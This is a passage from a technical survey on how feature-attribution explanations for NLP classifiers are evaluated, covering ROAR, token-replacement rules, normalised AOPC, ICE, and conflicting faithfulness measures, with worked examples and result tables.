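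This looks like a clear win for retraining, but the linear model in the experiment does use those 12 features. With enough data, its weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a}-\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2+0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

The second term gives the uninformative features non-zero weights, which let the model estimate the noise $\eta$ and subtract it. Removing these features disrupts that calculation. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four remaining features instead, so its steady accuracy doesn't show that the original model didn't need the other 12.

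Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the explanations. They argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the removed features were very probably informative to the original model too.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, extended the method to text. They replaced words with [MASK], which keeps the text the same length. They also had to account for redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a retrained model doesn't need "great" because it can learn from "liked". They therefore recomputed the attribution scores with the new model after masking each further 10% of the tokens, so that "liked" can rank highest once "great" is masked.

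The experiments covered RoBERTa and an LSTM on eight datasets. The summary score is the area between a method's curve and the curve for random masking, scaled so that 100% means an immediate drop to the accuracy on fully masked text. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa and −13.9% for the LSTM, which is worse than random masking. No explanation method was best in every test. Accuracy usually fell most within the first 10 or 20% of tokens masked, so the rankings were better at finding the most important words than at ordering the rest.

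Retraining can also let the model infer an input's label from which tokens were masked. Suppose an explanation method ranks "bad" first in negative reviews, and the test masks it there. The word then remains mainly in positive reviews, and the new model can learn to associate "bad" with positive reviews. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage of the label can make a good explanation look worse but can't make a bad one look better.

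They also concede that their test evaluates an architecture, not a particular trained model. This would be a serious drawback for layer-based rankings, because the test would take the token order from layer 9 of one network and grade it using another network, whose layer 9 may work differently.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the attribution scores of images improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add any information about the model. Blurring makes the test remove connected patches instead of scattered pixels, and removing patches does more damage even when they are chosen at random. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Rankings that remove whole phrases from a text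 might have a similar advantage, but these experiments covered only images.

### Five replacement rules

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove words from a text without retraining.

| Replacement rule | What happens to a removed token |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in the text, but no position can attend to it |
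| [MASK] | The [MASK] token takes its place |
| Deletion | It disappears, and the text becomes shorter |
| Zero vector | A vector of zeros replaces its input vector |
| Marginalisation | A language model proposes words for the gap, and the method combines the classifier's predictions for them |

The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2, ten times each with different random seeds. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every removal method removed the same tokens, so a difference in accuracy between methods shows how the model is affected by what each method leaves in their place.

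Hiding tokens with attention masks and replacing them with [MASK] worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2 for BERT, and by up to 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2 for RoBERTa. Replacing tokens with zero vectors was up to 10.45 points worse than using [MASK] for BERT on SST-2.

Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, although it should produce the most natural texts. This is possibly because fluent replacements can add new evidence. A language model could fill the gap in "a dull but ___ film" with "harmless", which changes the opinion instead of just removing part of it. With 80% of the words missing, the model also has little context for choosing replacements.

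For ordinary classifiers, Hase and colleagues recommend hiding tokens with an attention mask or replacing them with [MASK]. Deleting tokens is riskier, particularly for RoBERTa, so when a deletion test produces a steep curve, several points of the drop may come from the removal method alone.

### Why the random seed matters

Hase and colleagues partly disagree with the usual statement of the problem. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the probability to fall. Asking what would have happened if the damaged text had been familiar means asking about a different model.

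Hase and colleagues worry about how people understand the result. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its training data. On inputs unlike that data, the model's output also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning its tendencies before it learns from any data. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on such outputs "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

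Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. If [MASK] replaces the only word, every input becomes the same lone [MASK], so the importance of a word $w$ is

$$p(\text{positive}\mid w)-p(\text{positive}\mid\text{[MASK]})$$

The training data never contained [MASK], so it did little to determine the probability the model gives when [MASK] replaces a word. Suppose two training runs both give a probability of 0.90 with "moving" present, but with [MASK] in its place one gives 0.50 and the other 0.85. The word's importance is then 0.40 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about "moving". The same applies to the end of a degradation curve, where no words are left.

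### Training on texts with most words missing

Hase and colleagues make damaged texts familiar to the model through a method they call Counterfactual Training. Each text in a training batch appears twice, once whole and once with a random 50, 80, 90 or 95% of its tokens removed, and both copies have the same label. This lowered accuracy on whole texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

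This training made a much larger difference on damaged texts, raising BERT's accuracy on SNLI by up to 22.9 points compared with ordinary training. The gaps between replacement rules almost disappeared, though attention masks still beat zero vectors by 2.23 points with 80% of the tokens removed. For models trained this way, Hase and colleagues consider deletion acceptable too, alongside attention masks and [MASK].

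Comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points, which also complicates comparisons between models. Hase and colleagues explain that an ordinary model's confidence is easier to push to 0 or 1 with kinds of input it was not trained on. Some of its high comprehensiveness therefore comes from its response to damaged text.

Unlike ROAR, this approach uses the same model for the predictions and the test. But it requires control over how that model is trained. Someone who wants to explain a classifier already in use would have to train a new one, so the test would again evaluate a different model from the one they want to explain.

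*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* describes a training method that masks anywhere from 0 to 100% of the tokens in half of each batch. On average over 16 datasets, this did not reduce accuracy on unmasked texts. When every token was masked, RoBERTa classifiers trained the usual way did worse than always guessing the most common class. A model that had learned to handle such inputs should at least match that baseline, so the last points of an ordinary degradation curve are poor evidence about any ranking.

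Fine-tuning on damaged inputs can also be part of the evaluation, as in *F-Fidelity* (2024). To check this approach, the researchers degraded an explanation method with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct order of the resulting versions. *F-Fidelity* recovered that order better than existing tests did on images, time series and text.

### Winning the test by optimising its score

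An explanation method can also use the test score as its objective, which is a problem even when the inputs are familiar to the model. Hase and colleagues tried several such methods, including parallel local search, which starts from ten random sets of tokens, makes small changes to each, and keeps a change only if it improves the score. A simpler method, random search, draws random sets, scores them all and keeps the best. The researchers limited every method to a fixed number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation.

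These are the results for BERT after Counterfactual Training, in percentage points:

| Dataset | LIME, sufficiency (lower is better) | Random search | Parallel local search | LIME, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.08 | 15.38 | 14.16 | 75.34 | 84.63 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | −1.56 | −2.51 | −3.52 | 36.25 | 31.62 | 47.80 |
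| Evidence Inference | −14.92 | −12.69 | −20.33 | 33.97 | 26.48 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | 0.39 | −1.24 | −3.66 | 22.06 | 18.84 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | −5.90 | −5.97 | −9.77 | 28.57 | 22.19 | 26.96 |

Parallel local search was the only method compared that consistently beat random search. With ordinary models included, LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

Random search uses no information about how the classifier works. It does well because it can make repeated attempts and use the test score to choose between them, which LIME can't do. A method that optimises the score will tend to win the test, so winning is weak evidence that it explains the model. It may also show hindsight bias by finding words that are enough for the answer when the model actually relied on others.

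Zhou and Shah (2022) argue in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if researchers accept a score as a measure of quality, it makes more sense to optimise explanations for it directly than to design explanation methods on other principles and hope for a high score. They built a ranking one word at a time with a beam search that kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On film-review sentences, the beam search achieved a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for random order. It also did well on average on scores it hadn't optimised and was competitive on tests with known answers. They found no strong evidence that it exploited quirks of the model.

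So an optimised explanation can be good, but the evidence for that comes from the other tests. Zhou and Shah point out that for any explanation method, someone could invent a score that ranks it first.

A milder form of the same circularity arises when a method and a test remove words in the same way. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods that score a word by the effect of removing it. One deletes the word, and the other replaces it with words that BERT proposes. The paper runs two versions of the degradation test on BERT classifiers and measures the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. The e-SNLI dataset is SNLI with human-written explanations.

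| Dataset | How the test removes words | Method that deletes | Method that replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| SST-2 | BERT's top suggestion | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| e-SNLI | BERT's top suggestion | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method outperforms the other when the test removes words the same way that method does, so which method looks better depends on which test is run.

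The score can rise even when the explanations stay the same. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, put a BERT classifier inside a program that detects whether an input is a whole text, only the top 10% of its tokens, or the text with those tokens removed. The program passes whole texts to the classifier as usual. It sets the probability of the original class to 0 when the top tokens are removed and to 1 when only the top tokens are present.

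On film reviews, the program raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the F1 score on whole reviews. Even randomly chosen tokens scored 0.65 with the program, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. Comprehensiveness therefore depends on how a classifier handles inputs that never occur in normal use. These results don't show how wrong ordinary tests are, because nobody would build such a classifier by accident.

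Hsia and colleagues also used explanations that only encoded the predicted label to get the best possible scores from EVAL-X, an evaluation model trained on randomly masked texts. Training on masked texts therefore doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation.

### The first words to go

The removal itself probably does little damage at the very start of a curve. Pham and colleagues tested BERT classifiers by removing one token, and by deleting about half the tokens at random, as LIME does, and measured how many points of accuracy the classifiers lost in each case.

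| What they removed | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One token, replaced with BERT's help | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| About half the tokens, deleted | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

Most single deletions leave the answer unchanged, and a more natural replacement makes little difference. So if a test removes one word at a time and the probability collapses at the first step, the gap in the sentence probably isn't the cause, and the removed word probably mattered. A small first drop is harder to interpret because another word may supply the same evidence. These figures measure accuracy, which can stay the same even when the probability changes a lot.

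Realistic replacements can also fail, because a predictable token may be replaced with itself. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability close to 1 as the word before "air balloons". The method therefore puts "hot" back, and its importance comes out near zero however the classifier uses it. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer three times, the score stayed near zero.

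Many tests, however, start by removing more than one word. MultiRC texts average 299 tokens, so a test that begins at 10% removes about 30 of them before its first measurement. AOPC also gives late steps the same weight as early ones. Two rankings can get similar totals even if one finds the important words early and the other causes most of its drop after the text has stopped making sense, so the first few points deserve more attention than the average.

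### Comparing explanations with random token sets

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) address the problem in *ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) by running the test with two replacement rules and comparing each explanation with random sets of tokens of the same size. ICE keeps the top 20% of tokens and removes the rest, so it is closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness.

One rule deletes the other 80%. The other, called retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out tokens that give away the label. The share of the original prediction that survives is

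$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty text})}$$

where $s$ is the prediction score. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. An explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72 and NSR is 0.79. With random words in their place, the score is 0.61 and NSR is 0.39.

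The test then draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation should get about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty treat anything above 55% as positive evidence.

The researchers applied ICE to seven text-generating language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and prompted them to classify. Each of the four English tasks had 500 examples, and the explanations came from attention weights or gradients. For attention-based explanations, changing the replacement rule moved the win rate across the 55% line in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. The table shows these five and one case where the rules agree.

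| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2-2.6B, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

With Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, explanations that look excellent under deletion look worse than random under infill. On the long IMDB reviews, four of the seven models had higher win rates with infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while infill preserves its length.

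Replacing removed tokens with placeholders works best for BERT but badly for GPT-2. In a smaller trial with GPT-2 on SST-2, the win rate for attention was 59.8% when the test deleted tokens but about 13% when it replaced them with placeholders. BERT learned to handle [MASK] in pre-training, whereas GPT-2 has no equivalent token.

Under deletion, explanations had win rates below 50% in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of them for gradients. In some reviews, gradients from Llama-3.1 gave the highest score to "a" and ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous", with a win rate of 0%. But nine of the 18 win rates are between 45 and 50%, and the paper's confidence intervals for its less extreme win rates extend four to six points either way, so those nine explanations may be no worse than random. The other nine look more clearly worse than random, particularly gradients from GPT-2 on e-SNLI, at 29.5%.

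The random sets also help check high raw scores. In a separate comparison on reasoning steps instead of tokens, Basu and Chakraborty counted a comprehensiveness score above 0.5 as a pass. The result differed from ICE's in 53 of 120 cases, and 49 of those passed on comprehensiveness but not on ICE. Removing random steps instead often did similar damage.

Their results for BERT look discouraging. Here they used 100 random sets and measured the share of texts for which the explanation was significantly better than random. On IMDB, the share was 57.4% for gradients, 33.2% for attention and zero for LIME and integrated gradients. On SST-2, it was 11.4% for LIME and zero for the other three. On the remaining three datasets, it was zero for every method.

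Those zeros may come partly from the statistical test. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value for a text is 1/101. Basu and Chakraborty correct for testing many texts at once, with a false discovery rate of 10%. If the correction covers all 500 texts in a dataset, either at least 50 texts will be significant or none will. A dataset with a zero could therefore still contain dozens of texts with good explanations, and more random sets would be needed to find them.

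ICE leaves the model unchanged, which suits an audit of a classifier already in use. But its inputs aren't natural, because a review with four fifths of its words taken from other reviews is unlike anything in the training data. Agreement between the two rules is better evidence than either result alone, but both results could be wrong in the same direction. The layer rankings for BERT and RoBERTa lack even this check, since neither study repeated its ranking under a second rule.

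### Controlling how much text remains

Some newer tests for text generators avoid a fixed cut-off by treating each attribution score as a probability. If a token has a score of 0.8, a "soft" sufficiency test keeps it 80% of the time and otherwise replaces its input vector with zeros. The matching comprehensiveness test keeps it 20% of the time. Both then measure how much the model's next-token distribution changes.

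Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours explanation methods with high average scores on sufficiency, because they keep more of the text. The expected share of tokens kept is simply the average score. Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

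$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives the words of "a dull but moving film" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives the square roots of these numbers. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 30% of the text on average and the second 49%. With a target of 0.30, the correction leaves the first method's scores unchanged and squares the second's, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0 to 1 and plot the whole curve.

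The Grad-ELLM paper tests the corrected scores mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Its own explanation method does well on comprehensiveness, but no method dominates on sufficiency. The paper also proposes running the test in two ways. The model either recomputes its attention weights for the damaged text or keeps the weights from the original run. With the original weights, the output changes mainly because content was lost, not because attention moved to other words.

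The correction equalizes the amount of text removed, but the model still receives unfamiliar input. Each random draw sets whole input vectors to zero, and zero vectors were among the weaker replacement rules when Hase and colleagues tested BERT. Huang and Chan used different models, so the size of the problem may differ. Even with equal amounts of text removed, a comparison between two explanation methods can depend on the model's outputs for inputs it never learned to handle.

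## When degradation scores can be compared

Degradation scores from two models may not be comparable, even if both models handle missing input perfectly and both explanations are exactly right. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two models simple enough to work out by hand.

### Two correct explanations with different scores

Each model takes four binary features and adds up the weights of those that are present. Model A has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model B has weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With all four features present, both models output 1.0. The weights are the correct attribution scores because removing a feature always lowers the output by its weight.

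Removing the features from the largest weight down gives these drops:

| Features removed | Drop, model A | Drop, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Edin and colleagues define comprehensiveness as this average, the AOPC over the whole order. Their version of sufficiency removes the lowest-ranked features first and averages the drops the same way, so lower scores are better. On sufficiency, model A scores 0.50 and model B scores 0.35. B therefore does better on both measures, although neither explanation contains a mistake. B relies on fewer features, so a single removal causes most of the drop.

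A wrong explanation of B can even score the same as the right explanation of A. Suppose a method removes B's features in the order 0.2, 0.7, 0.0, 0.1, wrongly putting the most important one second. The drops are 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75.

### Words that work together

Interactions between features can shift the scores further. Two more models from the same paper combine the features in pairs:

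$$f_{\mathrm{OR}}=0.7(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3(x_3\lor x_4)$$

$$f_{\mathrm{AND}}=0.7(x_1\land x_2)+0.3(x_3\land x_4)$$

The OR model is like a review with two enthusiastic words, either of which is enough for a positive prediction. The AND model is like "not good", where the meaning depends on both words.

In the OR model, removing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still there. The most damaging order removes $x_1$ and $x_2$, then $x_3$ and $x_4$, with cumulative drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, which average 0.60. In the AND model, removing $x_1$ causes a drop of 0.7, and removing $x_3$ next adds the other 0.3. The cumulative drops are 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.925.

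| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| A (weights spread out) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B (one large weight) | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst order for the AND model scores higher than the best order for the OR model. A researcher who compared raw scores would conclude that even a deliberately bad explanation of the AND model was more faithful than the best explanation of the OR model.

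### Rescaling by the limits

The proposed remedy, normalised AOPC, places each score between the lowest and highest that any order could achieve for the same model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{upper}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}$$

The correct rankings for models A and B now both score 1. The wrong ranking for B scores (0.75 − 0.35)/0.55, or about 0.73. These scores use the formula in the paper's algorithm. The paper's printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead, which would make every score 1 lower, so a perfect ranking would score 0.

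The normalised score is undefined when the order makes no difference. If a model has four equal weights, every order has an AOPC of 0.625, and the normalised score is zero divided by zero. If the limits are very close together, the division turns tiny differences into large ones.

For short texts, Edin and colleagues find the limits by trying every order of the tokens. Twelve words have about 479 million orders, though only 4,096 different sets of removed words, so a program that stored its results would need far fewer passes through the model. For longer texts they use a beam search, adapted from the one that Zhou and Shah used to optimise explanations. The search for the upper limit works as follows:

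1. Start with an empty order and choose a beam size $B$.
2. Extend every order in the beam with each token it doesn't yet contain.
3. Mask the tokens in each extended order, run the classifier, and add the fall in probability to that order's running total.
4. Keep the $B$ orders with the highest totals.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the orders contain every token, then divide the best total by the number of tokens.

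A second search keeps the lowest totals and finds the lower limit. For $N$ tokens and a beam size of $B$, this takes about $BN^2$ passes through the model, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC. With a beam size of 5 on BERT, it took around a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. The limits don't depend on the explanation, so researchers can reuse them for every method they test on the same model and texts.

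Edin and colleagues chose the beam size by doubling it until two doublings in a row barely changed the limits. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. Text length can't explain the difference, because the Yelp and IMDB reviews were longer than the news items. With a beam of 1,000, a news item of 37 words, the median in their sample, takes about 1.4 million passes.

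They suspect that some words in the news items affect the prediction only when several go together. The OR model shows how this could make a small beam search set the upper limit too low. At the first step every removal causes a drop of zero, so a beam of one cannot distinguish $x_1$ from $x_3$. If it happens to start with $x_3$, it continues with $x_4$ and ends at 0.40 instead of 0.60. A good ranking can then get a normalised score above 1.

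### What normalising changed

The experiments covered twelve public classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On 339 very short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of the degradation score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Because the two models differ in architecture and training data, this comparison doesn't show how much the limit would differ between two models trained for the same task.

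Edin and colleagues then ranked the models for each explanation method, and the methods for each model, before and after normalising. The table shows how well the two rankings agree, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
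|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods. On AG News, the correlation between comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalising was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. However, AG News had only three models, so even a small change in order lowers the correlation sharply. Swapping two neighbours in a list of three lowers it from 1 to 0.33. Without ties, a single pair of such lists can't produce 0.25, so the figure is presumably an average over explanation methods. On SNLI, however, normalising left the order of the models for sufficiency unchanged.

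The effect was larger on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that long texts contain many words the model ignores, and that the steps removing those words dilute the differences. Adding 96 irrelevant features to models A and B supports this explanation, because the best order then scores 0.990 for A and 0.996 for B, shrinking the gap from 0.15 to 0.006. A test that stops after the first 10 or 20% of words avoids much of this dilution, and the model's limits may matter more in such a test.

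Scores can still differ between models after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for its RoBERTa counterpart. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the simplifying assumptions of explanation methods less well, but they did not test this. The score measures how close a ranking comes to the most damaging order, and that order may partly reflect how the model handles unfamiliar text.

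### Layers of one model

A comparison between the layers of one fixed classifier doesn't have this problem. The limits depend on the classifier, the text and the rules of the test, but not on the layer that supplied the ranking. If $U(x)$ and $L(x)$ are the upper and lower limits for text $x$, then for layers 8 and 9

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}_9(x)-\mathrm{NAOPC}_8(x)=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}_9(x)-\mathrm{AOPC}_8(x)}{U(x)-L(x)}$$

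The denominator is positive, so the layer with the higher raw score for a text also has the higher normalised score. Raw scores are therefore enough to compare token orders within a sweep like those on BERT and RoBERTa, as long as every layer gets the same texts, replacement rule, protected tokens and number of steps.

Averages over many texts are slightly harder to compare because each text has its own limits. Suppose one text allows AOPC scores from 0 to 0.1 and another from 0 to 0.8. Layer 8 scores 0.10 and 0.40 on them, and layer 9 scores 0.02 and 0.50. Layer 9 ranks higher on the raw averages, 0.26 to 0.25, but layer 8 ranks higher on the normalised averages, 0.75 to 0.41. The raw average gives more weight to texts whose predictions are easy to disturb, while the normalised average counts every text's range equally. This difference in weighting is why normalising can change the order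 of explanation methods within a model. Checking both averages is useful when two layers have similar scores.

Raw scores can't show whether layer 9 of BERT gives better explanations than layer 7 of RoBERTa. The same applies to two copies of BERT with different fine-tuning, and Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even if the copies differ only in their random seed. Scores from early exits also need normalising. Classifiers attached after layers 6 and 9 share most of their weights, but they compute different outputs from the same text, so each has its own score limits.

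### Shortened and retrained models

Comparisons between models are still common. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare raw AOPC across models, including Hase and colleagues' study of removal rules.

A more recent example is the work on removing attention layers by Tropeano and colleagues, who compared raw scores from before and after the removal, although two of the four researchers had also worked on *Normalized AOPC*. These are the results for LIME's explanations of Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and film reviews (SST-2):

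| Task | Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0 | 0.836 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| BoolQ | 12 | 0.772 | 0.195 | 0.140 |
| BoolQ | 16 | 0.501 | −0.003 | 0.053 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| SST-2 | 12 | 0.573 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| SST-2 | 16 | 0.517 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

On BoolQ, comprehensiveness falls to about zero as the model gets worse. On SST-2, removing twelve layers more than doubles it, although accuracy falls there too. Taken literally, these scores would mean that pruning made the explanations worse on BoolQ and better on SST-2.

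Tropeano and colleagues conclude that removing attention layers makes explanations less faithful, but they acknowledge that lower confidence may account for part of the effect. The probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so the maximum possible score is lower for a less confident model. With 16 layers removed, Mistral's accuracy on BoolQ is no better than guessing. If the model hardly responds to the text, no ranking can score well.

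They also found that LIME's agreement with human annotations stayed fairly stable, which suggests that some of the change comes from how the shortened models respond to token removal. However, the sets of top-ranked words tended to overlap less as more layers were removed. Computing each model's highest and lowest possible scores would help separate a worse ranking from a narrower range of scores.

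Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found a similar problem with another score. They masked words in order of importance until the predicted class changed, and gave higher scores to explanations that needed fewer masked words. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa detected toxic comments almost equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. Yet the explanation score was 30.4 for BERT and 11.8 for RoBERTa, whose prediction never changed on 86% of the comments.

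An earlier study suggested that RoBERTa's low scores might mean it was less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues point out that about 91% of the comments are not toxic, and removing words from a harmless comment is unlikely to make it toxic. A model that sensibly keeps its answer therefore gets the worst possible score. They conclude that such scores are useful for comparing explanations of one model, but not for comparing models. Normalised AOPC would also be hard to use on these comments if RoBERTa's probabilities barely change, because the upper and lower limits used for normalisation would be nearly equal.

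### Measures that disagree

For one model and one input, the best explanation can depend on the measure. In the OR model, removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ first gives the best comprehensiveness, 0.60. The best sufficiency, 0.325, requires one feature from each pair at the top of the ranking, because one is enough to keep its pair's contribution. The order $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ achieves this, but its comprehensiveness is only 0.425. No ranking is best on both measures, so not every model has an explanation that is optimal on both. Zhou and Shah had suggested that one explanation could be, because their optimised rankings beat all the other methods on each measure.

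Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example with a third measure. Infidelity, despite its name, also measures faithfulness, and lower is better. It measures how well the attribution scores $\phi$ predict the change in the model's score $s$ when a perturbation $I$ alters the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\right]$$

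In the example, the model's score is 20 with all four features, a, b, c and d, present. Removing only a, b, c or d lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Each perturbation removes one feature, so infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's attribution score and the drop in the model's score when that feature is removed. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the two highest-ranked features.

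| Explanation | Scores for a, b, c, d | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | a, b | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | b, c | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | c, d | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on a different measure. Explanation 1 perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on sufficiency because its top two features, a and b, produce a score of only 1 on their own. Explanation 3 ranks first on comprehensiveness because removing c and d leaves only a and b. Explanation 2 ranks first on sufficiency because b and c alone produce a score of 7.

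Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't behaving oddly. Dividing everything by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any order. Normalising each measure wouldn't remove the disagreement either, because it can't change the order of explanations for a single model and input.

This example proves that the measures can conflict, but not that they often do. Zhou and Shah provide some evidence from real text. They trained classifiers on data in which an inserted sentence determined the label, so a good explanation should highlight that sentence's words. In one version of the test, plain gradients found 70% of these words and Shapley values found 61%. On an ordinary sentiment classifier, however, gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.327 and Shapley values 0.612. Comprehensiveness was therefore a poor guide to which method would find the inserted words,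 though the two results don't directly contradict each other because they come from different classifiers.

### Tests that resemble the method

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise the more basic objection that a degradation test is itself an explanation method, because it measures how much words matter. A test that deletes a single word is identical to leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it. Such a test would measure how closely a method resembles leave-one-out instead of how faithful it is.

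Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out always gets the best possible score when a test deletes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the prediction changes. This follows from how the method and the test are defined.

Ju and colleagues also show the effect on a BERT sentiment classifier. They compared leave-one-out with Marg, which replaces a word with BERT's suggestions, and HEDGE, which scores a stretch of text by replacing all the other words with padding. Higher scores are better in every column.

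| Method | Test deletes important words | Test replaces them with BERT's suggestions | Test pads unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared deletion with replacement. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these tests to compare explanation methods quantitatively.

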